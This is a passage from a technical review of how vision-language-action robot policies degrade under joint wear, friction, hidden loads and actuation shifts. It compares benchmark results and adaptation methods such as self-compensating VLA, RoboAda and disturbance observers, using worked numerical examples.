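π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 29.5 per cent when all seven joints had aged, and to 55.6 per cent when only the elbow had aged and the other joints kept their small normal errors. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, also found that added friction did the most harm in the elbow. They multiplied the simulator's normal friction by 150 in one joint at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 87.9 per cent of episodes when the sixth joint was stiff, but in only 9.6 per cent when the elbow, the fourth joint, was stiff.

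Lee and colleagues also tested π0 with one type of error at a time, at full strength in all joints. π0 succeeded in 74.1 per cent of episodes with compliance, 68.0 per cent with backlash, 36.8 per cent with friction and 21.1 per cent with gravity error. The constant gravity error reduced success more than Heavy Payload, which applied the same error only while the gripper held something. Timing probably explains the difference, since an arm that sags from the start may never reach the object.

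The effects of friction, backlash and compliance roughly multiply. Friction alone leaves π0 with 40 per cent of its normal success rate, and backlash alone leaves it with 75 per cent. Multiplying the two effects would reduce the normal success rate of 91.1 per cent to 27.5 per cent, close to the 26.8 per cent measured for Aged Transmission. Including compliance gives 22.3 per cent, compared with a measured 23.0. By the same calculation, restoring normal friction would be the most useful single repair to the fully aged arm, raising success to about 55 per cent. Removing the backlash would raise it to only 30 per cent, and restoring the stiffness to 27.

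The two Thermal Drift scenarios are less realistic than their names suggest. An episode lasts at most 26 seconds, during which friction rises from 1.5 to 2 times its normal value. Real gearboxes take much longer to warm up, and their friction usually falls as they do. Over one episode, a cold joint would therefore behave like a joint with constant extra friction. The scenarios are a useful test of how a policy copes with rapid changes in friction, but they don't test how it copes with a cold gearbox.

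A test on a real arm gives some support to the Heavy Payload simulation. Lee and colleagues replayed a recorded pick-and-place movement on an AgileX Piper arm, with 1 kg of weights in the bowl it picked up, and measured how far the hand deviated from an unloaded replay. The deviation grew after the arm picked up the bowl, and the simulated payload reproduced this pattern better than random noise on the commands did. However, they had fitted the payload model to the same measurements, so the test shows that the model can describe this load but not that it can predict the effect of another.

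### Why noisy training commands helped little

One way to prepare a policy for inaccurate motion is to disturb its commands during training. Lee and colleagues tried domain randomization with random noise on the hand commands, and also the adversarial training introduced in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The adversarial method looks for the small change to each recorded command that the network fits worst, then trains the network on the changed command as well as the original.

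Neither random noise nor adversarial training helped much. Averaged over the seven scenarios, π0.5 rose from 49.1 per cent to 51.0 with random noise and 49.8 with adversarial training, while π0 fell from 41.7 per cent to 39.8 and 38.8 respectively. Under Heavy Payload, π0 lost more than 10 percentage points with either method.

Random noise differs from wear because much of it cancels out. Suppose each command is off by about 2 mm, forward or backward at random. After 20 commands, or one second, the typical total error is 2 × √20, or about 9 mm. If a sagging joint adds 2 mm in the same direction each time, the total is 40 mm. A policy can learn to ignore random noise and still not respond to the steady error from wear.

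This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training does help against some lasting errors. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it raised π0's success rate from 23.0 to 42.3 per cent when every command had the same error. Across five kinds of command noise, the average rose from 44.5 to 53.3 per cent. But unlike a constant error, errors from worn joints vary with pose, load and direction of movement.

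The training data are also limited, because Guo and colleagues change the recorded commands but have no simulator in the training loop to show where the changed commands would have taken the arm. The policy therefore gets no practice at recovering from the resulting positions. Jo and colleagues found that the states an arm reached under command noise differed markedly from those it reached with a locked joint. In their friction tests, adversarially trained π0.5 did slightly worse than ordinary π0.5 at all three friction levels, for example 59.4 against 61.4 per cent at the lowest.

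### Learning from the gap between command and motion

Lee and colleagues propose a method called self-compensating VLA, which changes the policy while the robot works. It needs no reward and no information about which joint is faulty. After each command a, the software measures the executed motion Δx and calculates the command-execution residual:

η = Δx − a.

It then sets a corrected target for that command:

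a_target = a − η.

If the policy commands 10 mm and the hand moves 7 mm, the residual is −3 mm and the target is 13 mm. The robot has already made this movement, so the target is used only for training. The next time the policy receives a similar image and joint reading, it should command slightly more than 10 mm.

Training leaves the original weights fixed and changes only a small LoRA addition to the part of the network that generates commands, equal to 0.085 per cent of π0's parameters. In simulation, the policy predicts 50 commands, carries out the first five and then takes a new observation. The software keeps the 32 most recent action chunks. Once it has 32, it updates the LoRA weights after every eighth chunk, using four stored chunks chosen at random. Each update takes about 50 ms.

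| Scenario | π0.5 with self-compensation | Change (points) | π0 with self-compensation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint errors | 95.8% | −1.2 | 92.6% | +1.5 |
| Heavy Payload | 56.8% | +12.7 | 42.8% | +0.5 |
| Thermal Drift-Stribeck | 60.5% | +6.4 | 50.6% | +4.5 |
| Thermal Drift-Backlash | 84.8% | +1.4 | 78.8% | +3.3 |
| Aged Transmission | 41.8% | +8.6 | 28.9% | +2.1 |
| Aged Joint-Uniform | 38.6% | +9.1 | 24.0% | +1.0 |
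| Aged Joint-Shoulder | 51.2% | +7.3 | 39.2% | +4.7 |
| Aged Joint-Elbow | 62.3% | +6.7 | 44.9% | +1.0 |
| Average of the seven scenarios | 56.6% | +7.5 | 44.2% | +2.5 |

Self-compensation had the highest success rate in every scenario with both policies. With 2,400 episodes per figure, changes of about a percentage point could be due to chance, but the average gains are too large for that. However, self-compensation recovered less than half of the lost performance, and with all joints aged, π0.5 still failed in more than 60 per cent of episodes.

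The residual was necessary for the improvement. When the researchers set it to zero, so that the policy trained on its own commands, π0 averaged 40.8 per cent, slightly below the unchanged policy.

The rule keeps adding correction even after the hand moves the right distance. In the example, the arm carries out 70 per cent of each command, so the policy should command 14.3 mm to move the hand 10 mm. But once it does, the residual is −4.3 mm and the new target is 18.6 mm. This happens because the software compares the motion with the latest command, which already includes the correction, instead of with the original policy's 10 mm target.

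This growth is limited by very small updates and a training penalty for moving the LoRA weights away from their starting values. Without the penalty, π0 averaged 41.8 per cent, almost exactly what it achieved with no adaptation. The simulated tests reset the weights for each scenario and each set of ten tasks, so they don't show whether the method would remain stable over months of work.

### Why subtracting the last residual made things worse

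A simpler method would leave the policy unchanged and correct its commands directly. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the average residual of the previous chunk from every command in the next one, π0's average success fell from 41.7 to 23.6 per cent. They conclude that the correction has to depend on what the robot currently observes rather than stay fixed for a whole chunk.

Suppose the arm again carries out 70 per cent of each command. The policy commands 10 mm to the right per step, the hand moves 7 mm, and the residual is −3 mm. The next three cases show what happens if the software subtracts this residual from a command in the following chunk:

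| Next command | Motion without correction | Command after correction | Motion with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm right | 7 mm right | 13 mm right | 9.1 mm right |
| 2 mm right | 1.4 mm right | 5 mm right | 3.5 mm right |
| 10 mm left | 7 mm left | 7 mm left | 4.9 mm left |

The correction helps only while the arm keeps moving at about the same speed and in the same direction. When the hand slows down to grasp something, the correction makes it overshoot. When the hand reverses, the correction reduces a movement that was already too small. A policy that learns from many examples can associate each correction with the right image and pose.

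A second likely reason is that some residual is normal. Even without added joint errors, π0's commands and movements differed by 23.4 per cent on average, yet it succeeded in 91.1 per cent of episodes. π0 had learned in training to issue commands that work with this lag, so removing all of the lag disturbs it.

Jo and colleagues found something similar with locked joints. They gave a controller perfect information about which joint was stuck and had it move the other joints to bring the hand as close as possible to each commanded pose. π0.5's success fell slightly, from about 48.5 to 46.8 per cent. Even the best possible correction at each step can leave small errors and put the arm in unfamiliar configurations, where the policy outputs worse commands.

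### A new arm and a one-year-old arm

Lee and colleagues also tested self-compensation on two real Piper arms, one new and one with a year of use. Three tasks involved moving a bowl onto a plate, and the fourth involved opening a drawer. The figures are averages over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each task.

| Arm and policy | Unchanged policy | Adversarial training | Self-compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
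| New arm, π0.5 | 43% | 52% | 76% |
| New arm, π0 | 40% | 47% | 72% |
| One-year-old arm, π0.5 | 43% | 50% | 74% |
| One-year-old arm, π0 | 38% | 49% | 71% |

Self-compensation raised success by 31 to 33 percentage points. Adversarial training also did better here than in simulation, with gains of 7 to 11 points. In a further test on the new arm, where the bowl or plate looked different, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts with self-compensation and 4 without it.

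The two arms gave almost the same results, and their residuals were also close, at 32.9 per cent for the new arm and 35.0 per cent for the older one. The experiment does not show either that a year of use causes little wear or that wear does not matter to a VLA.

The main reason is that each policy was trained on 30 demonstrations per task from its own arm. A person operating a worn arm by remote control watches the gripper and pushes a little further if it falls short. The demonstrations record those adjusted commands, so a policy that copies them learns to compensate for some of that arm's wear. To measure the effect of wear, the researchers could have trained a policy on the new arm and run it on the old one, or tested the same arm again after a year.

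The 2-point difference in residual could also reflect manufacturing differences, since there was only one arm of each age. A year of light use may wear a gearbox less than a month of heavy lifting. The residual includes ordinary delay as well as wear, because the software compares each target with the joint's position one thirtieth of a second later.

A larger residual does not necessarily mean a harder task. In the RoboStress tests of π0, Aged Transmission had the smallest residual of the seven scenarios (38.7 per cent) but the second-lowest success rate. Thermal Drift-Backlash had a larger residual (46.1 per cent) and by far the highest success rate. The real and simulated residuals use different units and time steps, so comparing them can't establish which scenario the older arm most resembles.

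The tests show that even a new arm doesn't move exactly as commanded, and that the method can help without information about the cause. But the gain is surprisingly large for so little training. If an attempt lasts 20 seconds, 25 attempts allow fewer than 200 updates, and each update changes a weight by only about one millionth. Plotting success against attempt number would help explain the gain. If the updates caused it, the first few attempts should fail about as often as those of the unchanged policy.

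### Disturbance observers

Engineers had a method for correcting execution errors long before VLAs. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, 2019) credits Ohnishi with proposing the disturbance observer in 1983 for a servo system. The observer compares the machine's measured motion with a model, treats the entire difference as one unknown disturbance, and cancels it. Some commercial motor drives now include one.

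Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, describe a version for the Piper arm. A model calculates the torque that the measured motion should have needed, τ_model, and the software subtracts the torque that it actually sent, τ_sent. It then smooths the result:

d(t) = 0.8·d(t−1) + 0.2·[τ_model(t) − τ_sent(t−1)].

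The controller subtracts d from its next torque command. If a payload applies a torque of −5 N·m to a joint, the controller gradually adds 5 N·m. At 50 updates a second, it supplies 67 per cent of the correction after 0.1 seconds and 89 per cent after 0.2 seconds.

Smoothing is necessary because the calculation uses small differences between noisy speed measurements. A faster filter would follow changes more closely but pass more noise to the motors. Sariyildiz and colleagues write that the sampling rate and delays also limit what an observer can do.

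An observer therefore handles a steady payload better than a change in the joint's direction. If friction is 5 N·m and changes sign when the joint turns back, the estimate is off by 10 N·m at that moment and still off by 3.3 N·m a tenth of a second later. Kim and colleagues list Stribeck friction, backlash and fast vibration among the effects that observers miss. Errors in the model also enter the estimate.

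They keep the observer and train a second policy to supply only what the observer misses. They limit the learned torque so that the tracking error stays within a calculated bound, provided the original controller meets certain stability conditions. Self-compensating VLA has no such bound. On the real arm, their method reduced tracking error by 27.8 per cent.

Lee and colleagues compared self-compensation with a simpler observer that corrects joint positions instead of torques. They used π0.5 on the new arm for one bowl task, with 25 attempts for each method:

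| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 12 |
| Disturbance observer | 14 |
| Self-compensation | 21 |
| Both | 20 |

When both methods ran together, the software measured the residual against the policy's command before the observer corrected it. Otherwise, the policy could have compensated for the observer's correction as well as the arm's error.

Self-compensation clearly did better than this observer, but the observer was a weak baseline. It took about half a second to supply 63 per cent of a correction, more than five times as long as the observer that Kim and colleagues built on. It also started from zero in every attempt, while the policy kept its adapted weights for all 25. The difference between 21 and 20 successes does not show whether combining the two methods helps or hurts.

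The observer also assumed that a perfect joint reaches its target by the next measurement, so it treated normal lag as a disturbance. *RoboAda* instead learns how the original robot responds. It raised π0.5's success rate from 45.7 to 75.7 per cent in *RoboAda*'s own versions of the RoboStress friction and gravity conditions.

All these methods depend on joint sensors that can detect the error. RoboStress takes its joint readings after adding backlash and compliance, so the readings give the links' actual positions. Many real joints have a sensor on the motor side of the gears. In the reversal example, such a sensor would show the motor turning back by 0.004 rad as commanded, and the residual would be zero even though the hand had not moved. Lee and colleagues suggest adding motion estimates from external sensors, such as a camera that tracks the hand.

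## Hidden loads and weakened motors that cameras cannot show

A camera image does not show a weight in a closed box or a weak motor. A policy that chooses its movements mainly from images therefore begins a task the same way with or without these problems. When one is present, the hand ends up too low or falls short.

### Thirteen properties at once

Most tests of robot policies change what the camera sees but not the physics. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied both, using 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for 13 physical properties and keeps them until the episode ends. For example, an object's mass can range from an eighth to four times its normal value, and the damping in the arm's joints from half to three times.

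| Policy | Normal conditions | Visual and layout changes | Physical changes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |

Visual and layout changes lower scores by at most 6 percentage points, while adding the physical changes lowers them by another 45 to 55. An expert planner first attempts every episode, and the benchmark discards those the planner cannot complete, so impossible tasks do not explain the drop. The first two columns come from published results, and Zhang and colleagues ran only the tests in the last column, so small differences in set-up could account for a few points, but hardly for 45.

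The physical causes of the failures are harder to identify because all 13 properties vary together. A camera can also detect some of these changes. The camera itself may move by up to 10 cm or turn by up to 10 degrees, and the table may be up to 8 cm lower than normal.

The friction coefficient goes down to 0.01. At that value, each of two fingertips holding a 100 g object has to press with about 49 N, compared with about 1 N at a coefficient of 0.5. The planner's check probably removes many of the episodes that would need such a grip.

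Success also depended heavily on the task. Fast-WAM succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes when shaking a bottle sideways and 11 per cent when putting bottles in a dustbin. The benchmark can record all 13 values for every episode, so a statistical model could estimate how much each property affects success.

### One property at a time

Changing one property at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied 11 hardware features of a simulated robot one by one on the LIBERO tasks. Moving the camera 20 degrees around the workspace and changing its distance by about a fifth cut average success from 93.2 to 44.8 per cent. With the table 1 to 10 cm higher or lower, π0.5 still succeeded in 92.2 per cent of episodes, but X-VLA succeeded in only 55.5 per cent. Visible changes could therefore explain a good part of the drop in RoboTwin-Phys.

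Hidden changes can be just as damaging. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tripled the stiffness of the arm's controller without changing the camera image. The success rate of Cosmos Policy fell from 98 to 15 per cent on one group of LIBERO tasks. A 30 N downward load on the hand reduced it to 9 per cent.

Some large physical changes have no effect, however. In a pilot test for *RoboAda*, multiplying the objects' mass by 20 and their friction by 0.1 left the policy's success unchanged. LIBERO's objects are unrealistically light, with a median of 23 g, so a typical object still weighed less than half a kilogram, which the controller could evidently lift without help.

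Training on varied images does little to help robots handle changes that cameras cannot show. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had extra training on altered scenes. The extra training raised the success rate from 59.0 to 78.7 per cent when the camera was moved, but changed it by at most 2 percentage points when commands were too strong or too weak, or when the controller ran at the wrong rate.

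### Inferring a change from the robot's own movement

RoboAda leaves the policy's weights and plans unchanged and corrects the commands before they reach the robot. It assumes that the policy usually chooses the right movement and that only the commands are wrong.

The method first uses an inverse dynamics model to calculate, from the observed motion, the command that would have caused that motion on the original, healthy robot. If the policy sends a command of 0.4 and the arm moves as a healthy arm would after a command of 0.2, the inverse model returns 0.2. *RoboAda* calls this number a hindsight label. The labels come from the arm's own joint and hand measurements, so they need no human judgement or reward.

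RoboAda then compares three hypotheses about how a command x relates to its label ν, separately for each direction of movement or rotation:

- **The robot is unchanged:** ν = x.
- **The robot scales and shifts every command:** ν = ax + b.
- **The shift depends on the robot's state z:** ν = ax + b(z).

The first hypothesis has nothing to fit. The second covers a weak motor or a constant push, and the third covers a load that appears when the gripper closes or a joint that performs poorly only in certain poses.

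Before using new labels to update the fitted values, RoboAda checks how well each hypothesis predicted them. After each action chunk, the score L of a hypothesis changes to

L ← 0.6·L + 0.25·(log-probability of the new labels).

The weight of each hypothesis is proportional to exp(L). Suppose the second hypothesis beats the first by 8 units of log-probability in every chunk. After one chunk, its lead in L is 2, which makes its weight about 7 times as large as the first's. Because old scores fade, the lead levels off at 5, a weight ratio of about 150 to 1. If the robot recovers, the same fading lets the first hypothesis regain its weight.

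Finally, RoboAda chooses the command x that minimises the expected squared difference between the planned movement p and the movement that the hypotheses predict. If b is zero, the answer is

x = p · Σ wa / Σ w(a² + v),

where w is the weight of each hypothesis, a its estimate of the gain and v the uncertainty (variance) of that estimate. A larger v makes the correction smaller.

The preparation uses only data from the healthy simulated robot and invented changes to it. One inverse model, trained on 1,200 runs of Cosmos Policy, served all five policies in the LIBERO tests.

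### A robot that moves half as far as commanded

Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, the policy plans a movement of 0.4, and the robot carries out only half of each command. RoboAda sends the first chunk uncorrected because it has no evidence yet, and the arm moves by 0.2 per step. The next commands depend on how much weight RoboAda has moved from "unchanged" to "half strength". For simplicity, the table leaves out the third hypothesis and any uncertainty about the gain.

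| Weight on half strength | Command sent | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At equal weights, the command rises by only a fifth, from 0.4 to 0.48. Averaging the two possible commands, 0.4 and 0.8, would give 0.6, but the rule gives a lower value because doubling the command would make a healthy robot overshoot by a large amount.

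The correction stops working for large movements. If the robot carries out half of each command, a planned movement of 0.7 needs a command of 1.4, but the maximum is 1. The software sends 1 and the arm moves by 0.5, or 71 per cent of the plan. If the robot carries out only 30 per cent, every planned movement above 0.3 needs a command over the limit. The policy can make up the lost distance later, since it gets a new observation after each chunk, but the task takes longer.

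*RoboAda* reports the same pattern. Cosmos Policy predicts an image of where the arm should be at the end of each chunk. At half strength, the uncorrected robot covered half the predicted distance. RoboAda recovered most of the missing motion within four chunks, and the remaining shortfall was mostly in the largest planned movements.

The estimated gain took four to six chunks to reach its true value. At 16 commands per chunk and 20 commands a second, that is roughly 3 to 5 seconds, a substantial part of a short task. On shifts that only scale, offset or delay the commands, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 29.2 per cent of episodes without correction and 77.9 per cent with RoboAda. Success rose to only 82.9 per cent when the controller received the true values, so even perfect estimates would not have prevented every failure.

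### Eleven shifts and very heavy objects

The main tests used eleven hidden changes. In three of them, the robot carried out only 30 or 50 per cent of each command, in one case starting partway through the episode. Two added offsets to the commands, and two pushed the hand down, one constantly (20 N) and one only while it held something (35 N). Two cut a single joint's torque to 80 or 70 per cent of normal. Of the last two, one made the controller much softer and the other delayed every command by six steps. In a separate test, each object looked the same but was 100 times heavier.

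| Policy | Eleven shifts, no correction | Eleven shifts, RoboAda | Heavy objects, no correction | Heavy objects, RoboAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 76.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5% | 51.9% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 73.8% |
| π0.5 | 35.0% | 71.2% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| Average | 27.8% | 62.9% | 59.0% | 72.4% |

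Each policy attempted 4,400 episodes under the eleven shifts and 400 with the heavy objects, so chance cannot explain the average gains. The gain with heavy objects came mainly from tasks that involve lifting an object into a basket, where average success rose from 49.2 to 83.8 per cent. On another group of tasks, π0.5's success fell from 96 to 87 per cent with RoboAda. At 200 times the normal mass, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success only from 36.8 to 45.0 per cent.

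At 100 times normal mass, the median object weighs 2.3 kg and the heaviest weighs 13.6 kg, which is more than four times the rated payload of the real Franka arm. The test therefore includes some loads that a real arm should not be able to carry, whatever commands it receives.

RoboAda also worked on a simulated two-armed robot controlled by target joint angles. An offset of 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees) in every arm joint cut Fast-WAM's success rate to between 4.4 and 14.4 per cent, depending on the direction. Across five kinds of joint offset, RoboAda raised the average success rate from 24.9 to 78.8 per cent. A lasting offset is an easy case for this method because it matches the second hypothesis exactly.

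Cameras can help detect a hidden change after the robot has started moving. The gap between Cosmos Policy's predicted images and the real ones separated changed robots from healthy ones almost perfectly when the change was weak commands, a softer controller or a constant force. It was less reliable for loads that appeared only after the grasp. RoboAda does not use the predicted images, so it also works with policies that do not generate them.

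### Why a single fitted hypothesis follows random noise

The first hypothesis is useful even though the second can also describe a healthy robot, with a = 1 and b = 0. Fitted values are never exact, and the errors matter when the robot's motion is noisy.

Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 disturbs each command, and software estimates the offset b by averaging the last 16 labels. The true offset is zero, but the estimate is typically off by 0.3/√16 = 0.075. The software then applies this false correction to all 16 commands in the next chunk, adding a total error of 16 × 0.075 = 1.2. This is as large as the error the correction was meant to remove, because the noise partly cancels out over 16 commands and typically totals 0.3 × √16 = 1.2.

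The third hypothesis has more values to fit and can follow the noise even more closely. *RoboAda* measured the effect by running the fitted hypotheses alone with Cosmos Policy:

| Disturbance | No correction | Second hypothesis alone | Third hypothesis alone | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting offset in commands | 72.7% | 94.1% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Random noise averaging zero | 58.9% | 50.9% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
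| One sudden push | 44.0% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 61.0% |
| Eleven physical shifts | 26.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 75.6% |

For lasting changes, a single hypothesis works as well as all three. With random noise, the fitted hypotheses predict new labels no better than the unchanged one, so the weights stay roughly equal and the unchanged hypothesis limits the correction.

### Harm to an unchanged robot

Any method that always adapts can make a robot with nothing wrong with it perform worse. *RoboAda* compared seven other adaptation methods on Cosmos Policy, with and without hidden changes. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the share of episodes that must involve a hidden change before the method does more good than harm overall.

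| Method | What it adapts | Success with hidden changes | Success on an unchanged robot | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 33.0% | 95.0% | – |
| TTT layer | A small layer that trains itself during use | 30.2% | 47.5% | Never |
| AdaJEPA | Last layer of a prediction network | 39.8% | 93.8% | 15% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Corrections to a model's inputs and outputs | 42.5% | 87.5% | 44% |
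| RMA-style | An estimate of conditions from recent motion | 44.8% | 90.0% | 30% |
| JEPA-TTT | A prediction network, using all past labels | 45.5% | 86.3% | 41% |
| ALRA | A fitted gain and offset | 46.8% | 95.0% | 0% |
| GrBAL | A dynamics model, using the last 16 labels | 52.3% | 81.3% | 42% |
| RoboAda | Weights and values of three hypotheses | 69.6% | 95.0% | 0% |

GrBAL, which helped a six-legged robot walk without one of its legs, performed best of the seven methods under hidden changes. But it lowered success on the healthy robot by almost 14 points, so it would be worth running only if at least 42 per cent of episodes involved a hidden change. It updates its model after every chunk, even when the remaining prediction errors are only noise.

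RoboAda's advantage was smaller on the joint errors that Lee and colleagues designed for RoboStress, where RoboAda averaged 75.3 per cent and GrBAL 68.7 per cent. GrBAL did better when friction and gravity errors occurred together (62.5 against 55.0 per cent), but it again lowered a healthy robot's performance by about 22 points.

None of the seven methods was designed for a policy that issues action chunks, so the researchers rebuilt them all to use RoboAda's labels and its test for delays. The figures therefore compare ways of adapting rather than the original systems. The researchers developed RoboAda on Cosmos Policy, but it also led by 12 to 18 points on three other policies. With one of those, Fast-WAM, it lowered success on an unchanged robot from 86.3 to 82.5 per cent.

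Another safeguard is to limit the size of the correction. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) trained a second policy that changes each command by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In simulation, it raised success with a locked joint from 24.8 to 59.3 per cent, although its training had never included a fault in that joint. Success with healthy robots fell only slightly, from 91.4 to 90.8 per cent, whereas a classical method that shifts work to the joints that respond best lowered it to 81.6 per cent.

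A limit of 0.1 is too small to correct a robot at half strength, which may need a command of 0.4 raised to 0.8. Even so, when the same joint kept only 25 to 75 per cent of its motor strength, the second policy raised success from 44.2 to 62.3 per cent. A simpler network that processed the history of all the joints together did about as well, at 64.1 per cent. But on a real Franka arm with joints locked by software, the second policy succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the simpler network in 13.

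Training data must balance the performance of damaged robots against that of healthy ones. Khoshnazar and colleagues normally used healthy robots for 10 per cent of the training data. Raising this share to about 38 per cent increased the success rate of healthy robots from 90.8 to 92.3 per cent, but lowered success with the unfamiliar locked joint from 59.3 to 46.4 per cent.

*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps each proposed update separate from the policy that controls the robot and adopts it only if later observations support it. This is more cautious, but it leaves the robot uncorrected while the software waits for evidence.

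### Moving the arm before the task

RoboAda learns while the task is under way, so its first commands may knock something over. Liu and colleagues' method, PEA, spends 30 steps testing the arm in free space before each task. It moves the arm along or around one axis at a time, with two equal pushes in one direction and two in the other.

This pattern separates three kinds of error. A weak or overactive controller changes the size of the response, and latency moves it to later steps. The pushes add up to zero, so any leftover displacement must come from something else, such as a constant load. The software divides that displacement by 30 to find the drift per step. It then rescales the policy's commands and adds an offset to counter the load.

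Correcting for the size of a robot's response but not its delay can make the robot fail. Suppose the pushes are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the robot responds two steps late, so it moves by 0, 0, +1 and +1 over those four steps. The best-fitting gain is −0.5, and a correction based on it would reverse every command and double it. In simulation, Cosmos Policy without correction succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes with a one-step delay and 92 per cent with a two-step delay. It succeeded in none after a correction that ignored the delay, but in 98 and 99 per cent after one that included it.

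Software cannot compensate for a delay by sending commands early, because the policy has not computed them yet. PEA waits after each chunk of commands until the last one has taken effect, then gives the policy a new observation. RoboAda skips the outdated commands at the start of each chunk.

PEA raised success from 15 to 96 per cent with the stiffer controller and from 9 to 65 per cent with the 30 N load. But it lowered success from 79 to 62 per cent with a softer controller on another group of tasks. A change in stiffness is not quite the same as a change in gain, so an adaptation method can lower success even when it correctly detects a change.

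The probe also cannot measure an object that the robot has not picked up yet. In a small test on a real Piper arm, the researchers avoided this problem by attaching a hidden 200 g weight to the hand before the probe. π0.5 placed a cube correctly in 4 of 10 attempts without correction and 8 of 10 with the full method, a difference that could be due to chance. RoboAda can respond to a load that appears when the robot grasps an object, but all its tests were in simulation.

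### Estimating a payload from joint torques

RoboAda represents a heavy object as a downward offset in the hand's commands. This is enough to correct a slow lift, but weight and inertia affect a fast movement differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, present a method called PICR that keeps the two effects separate. It uses the equation of motion for a robot arm,

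H(q)·q″ + c(q, q′) + g(q) = τ,

where q is the vector of joint angles, q′ and q″ are the joint speeds and accelerations, and τ is the vector of motor torques. H describes inertia, g is the torque needed to hold the arm up, and c covers forces that depend on speed.

A 2 kg object held 0.5 m out from the shoulder adds about 10 N·m to the gravity torque g. It also adds 0.5 kg·m² to the inertia, so accelerating the joint at 4 rad/s² takes another 2 N·m. Both terms increase in proportion to the object's mass, but a network without this equation has to learn the two effects separately.

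PICR compresses the last 240 ms of joint angles, speeds and torques into four numbers, called the context. These numbers adjust the networks that calculate inertia and gravitational energy, but the networks' weights stay fixed during use. The approach resembles Rapid Motor Adaptation, except that the context feeds into an equation of motion instead of a policy.

Training used payloads of 0.1 to 2 kg. In the main test, a simulated Franka arm moved a 4.8 cm cube in a figure of eight while the cube's mass rose from 0.1 to 4 kg. PICR predicted the cube's position 300 ms ahead with an average error of 4.9 cm for masses in the training range and 6.8 cm for heavier ones. The best of the five other methods had errors of 6.1 and 11.2 cm, and the one without context reached 25.8 cm on the heavier masses. PICR's errors are still larger than the cube, so its predictions would be too rough for precise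 placement.

Two further tests suggest that the context represents the load. When the researchers gave the model a context from a 0.1 kg cube while the arm carried 3 kg, the predicted path drifted upwards and the error grew to 25.8 cm. When the payload jumped from 0.1 to 2 kg, the shoulder's inertia and gravity terms moved 90 per cent of the way to their required values within 200 ms. RoboAda is slower because it updates once per chunk and needs several chunks.

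However, PICR needs the mass and centre of mass of each payload during training, while RoboAda needs no data from changed robots. In a single training run without the mass and centre-of-mass labels, PICR's error on the heavier masses was 9.8 cm, compared with 6.9 cm with them. PICR has so far only predicted motion under torques supplied in advance and has not controlled a robot.

The test also left out slipping. Of 192 episodes with a growing payload, the researchers kept only the 33 in which the cube stayed firmly in the gripper. A real robot whose load quadruples may well drop it, and PICR's equation does not describe an object that slides between the fingers.

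Before the arm lifted the cube, the contexts for different masses largely overlapped. A robot could therefore raise an unfamiliar object by a centimetre and hold it for a quarter of a second, long enough to fill PICR's 240 ms history, before moving quickly.

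## Robots that work for months

Most of the tests described so far lasted seconds or minutes. Over months of work, a robot's finger pads wear thin, its camera mount moves, its cables and tendons stretch, and its batteries hold less charge. Each day's change may be too small to notice. When a technician replaces a worn part, the repair reverses months of gradual change in an afternoon.

### Slow changes and sudden repairs

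If a camera mount turns by 0.1 degrees a week, an object one metre away appears to move by 1.7 mm a week. A robot that tolerates errors of 5 mm starts to miss near the end of the third week. After twelve weeks, the error is 21 mm.

A displaced camera mount affects every episode from the start. In the LIBERO-MAX tests, Zhang and colleagues also tried weaker camera shifts on X-VLA, which did less harm. But even at a quarter of the original strength, X-VLA succeeded 15.7 percentage points less often when the camera shifted before the task began than when it shifted partway through. At full strength, the robot never got near the object in just over half of the runs that failed after an early shift.

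Stretching in the tendons, the cords that pull a robot's fingers closed, causes a similar error in the hand. If a tendon that passes 10 mm from a joint's axis stretches by 1 mm, the joint stops about 6 degrees short, and the tip of a 5 cm finger ends up 5 mm from where the same command put it in training. The battery also wears. One that has lost a fifth of its capacity runs for 3 hours and 12 minutes instead of 4 hours, so the robot has to leave its station more often.

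Repairing a robot can make its policy fail if the policy has adapted to the fault. If engineers fine-tune a policy while the camera is 2 cm off, it learns to reach 2 cm to one side of where objects appear. When a technician straightens the mount, the policy still reaches to that side and misses by 2 cm.

Small changes to a robot or its surroundings can stop it from working. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) reports that a learned policy failed when the researchers tied or loosened a cable along the arm, and when they removed a red block that had been in the background during training. They cropped the images to the work area and fitted pulleys that return the cables to the same position after every movement.

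### Ageing in soft robots

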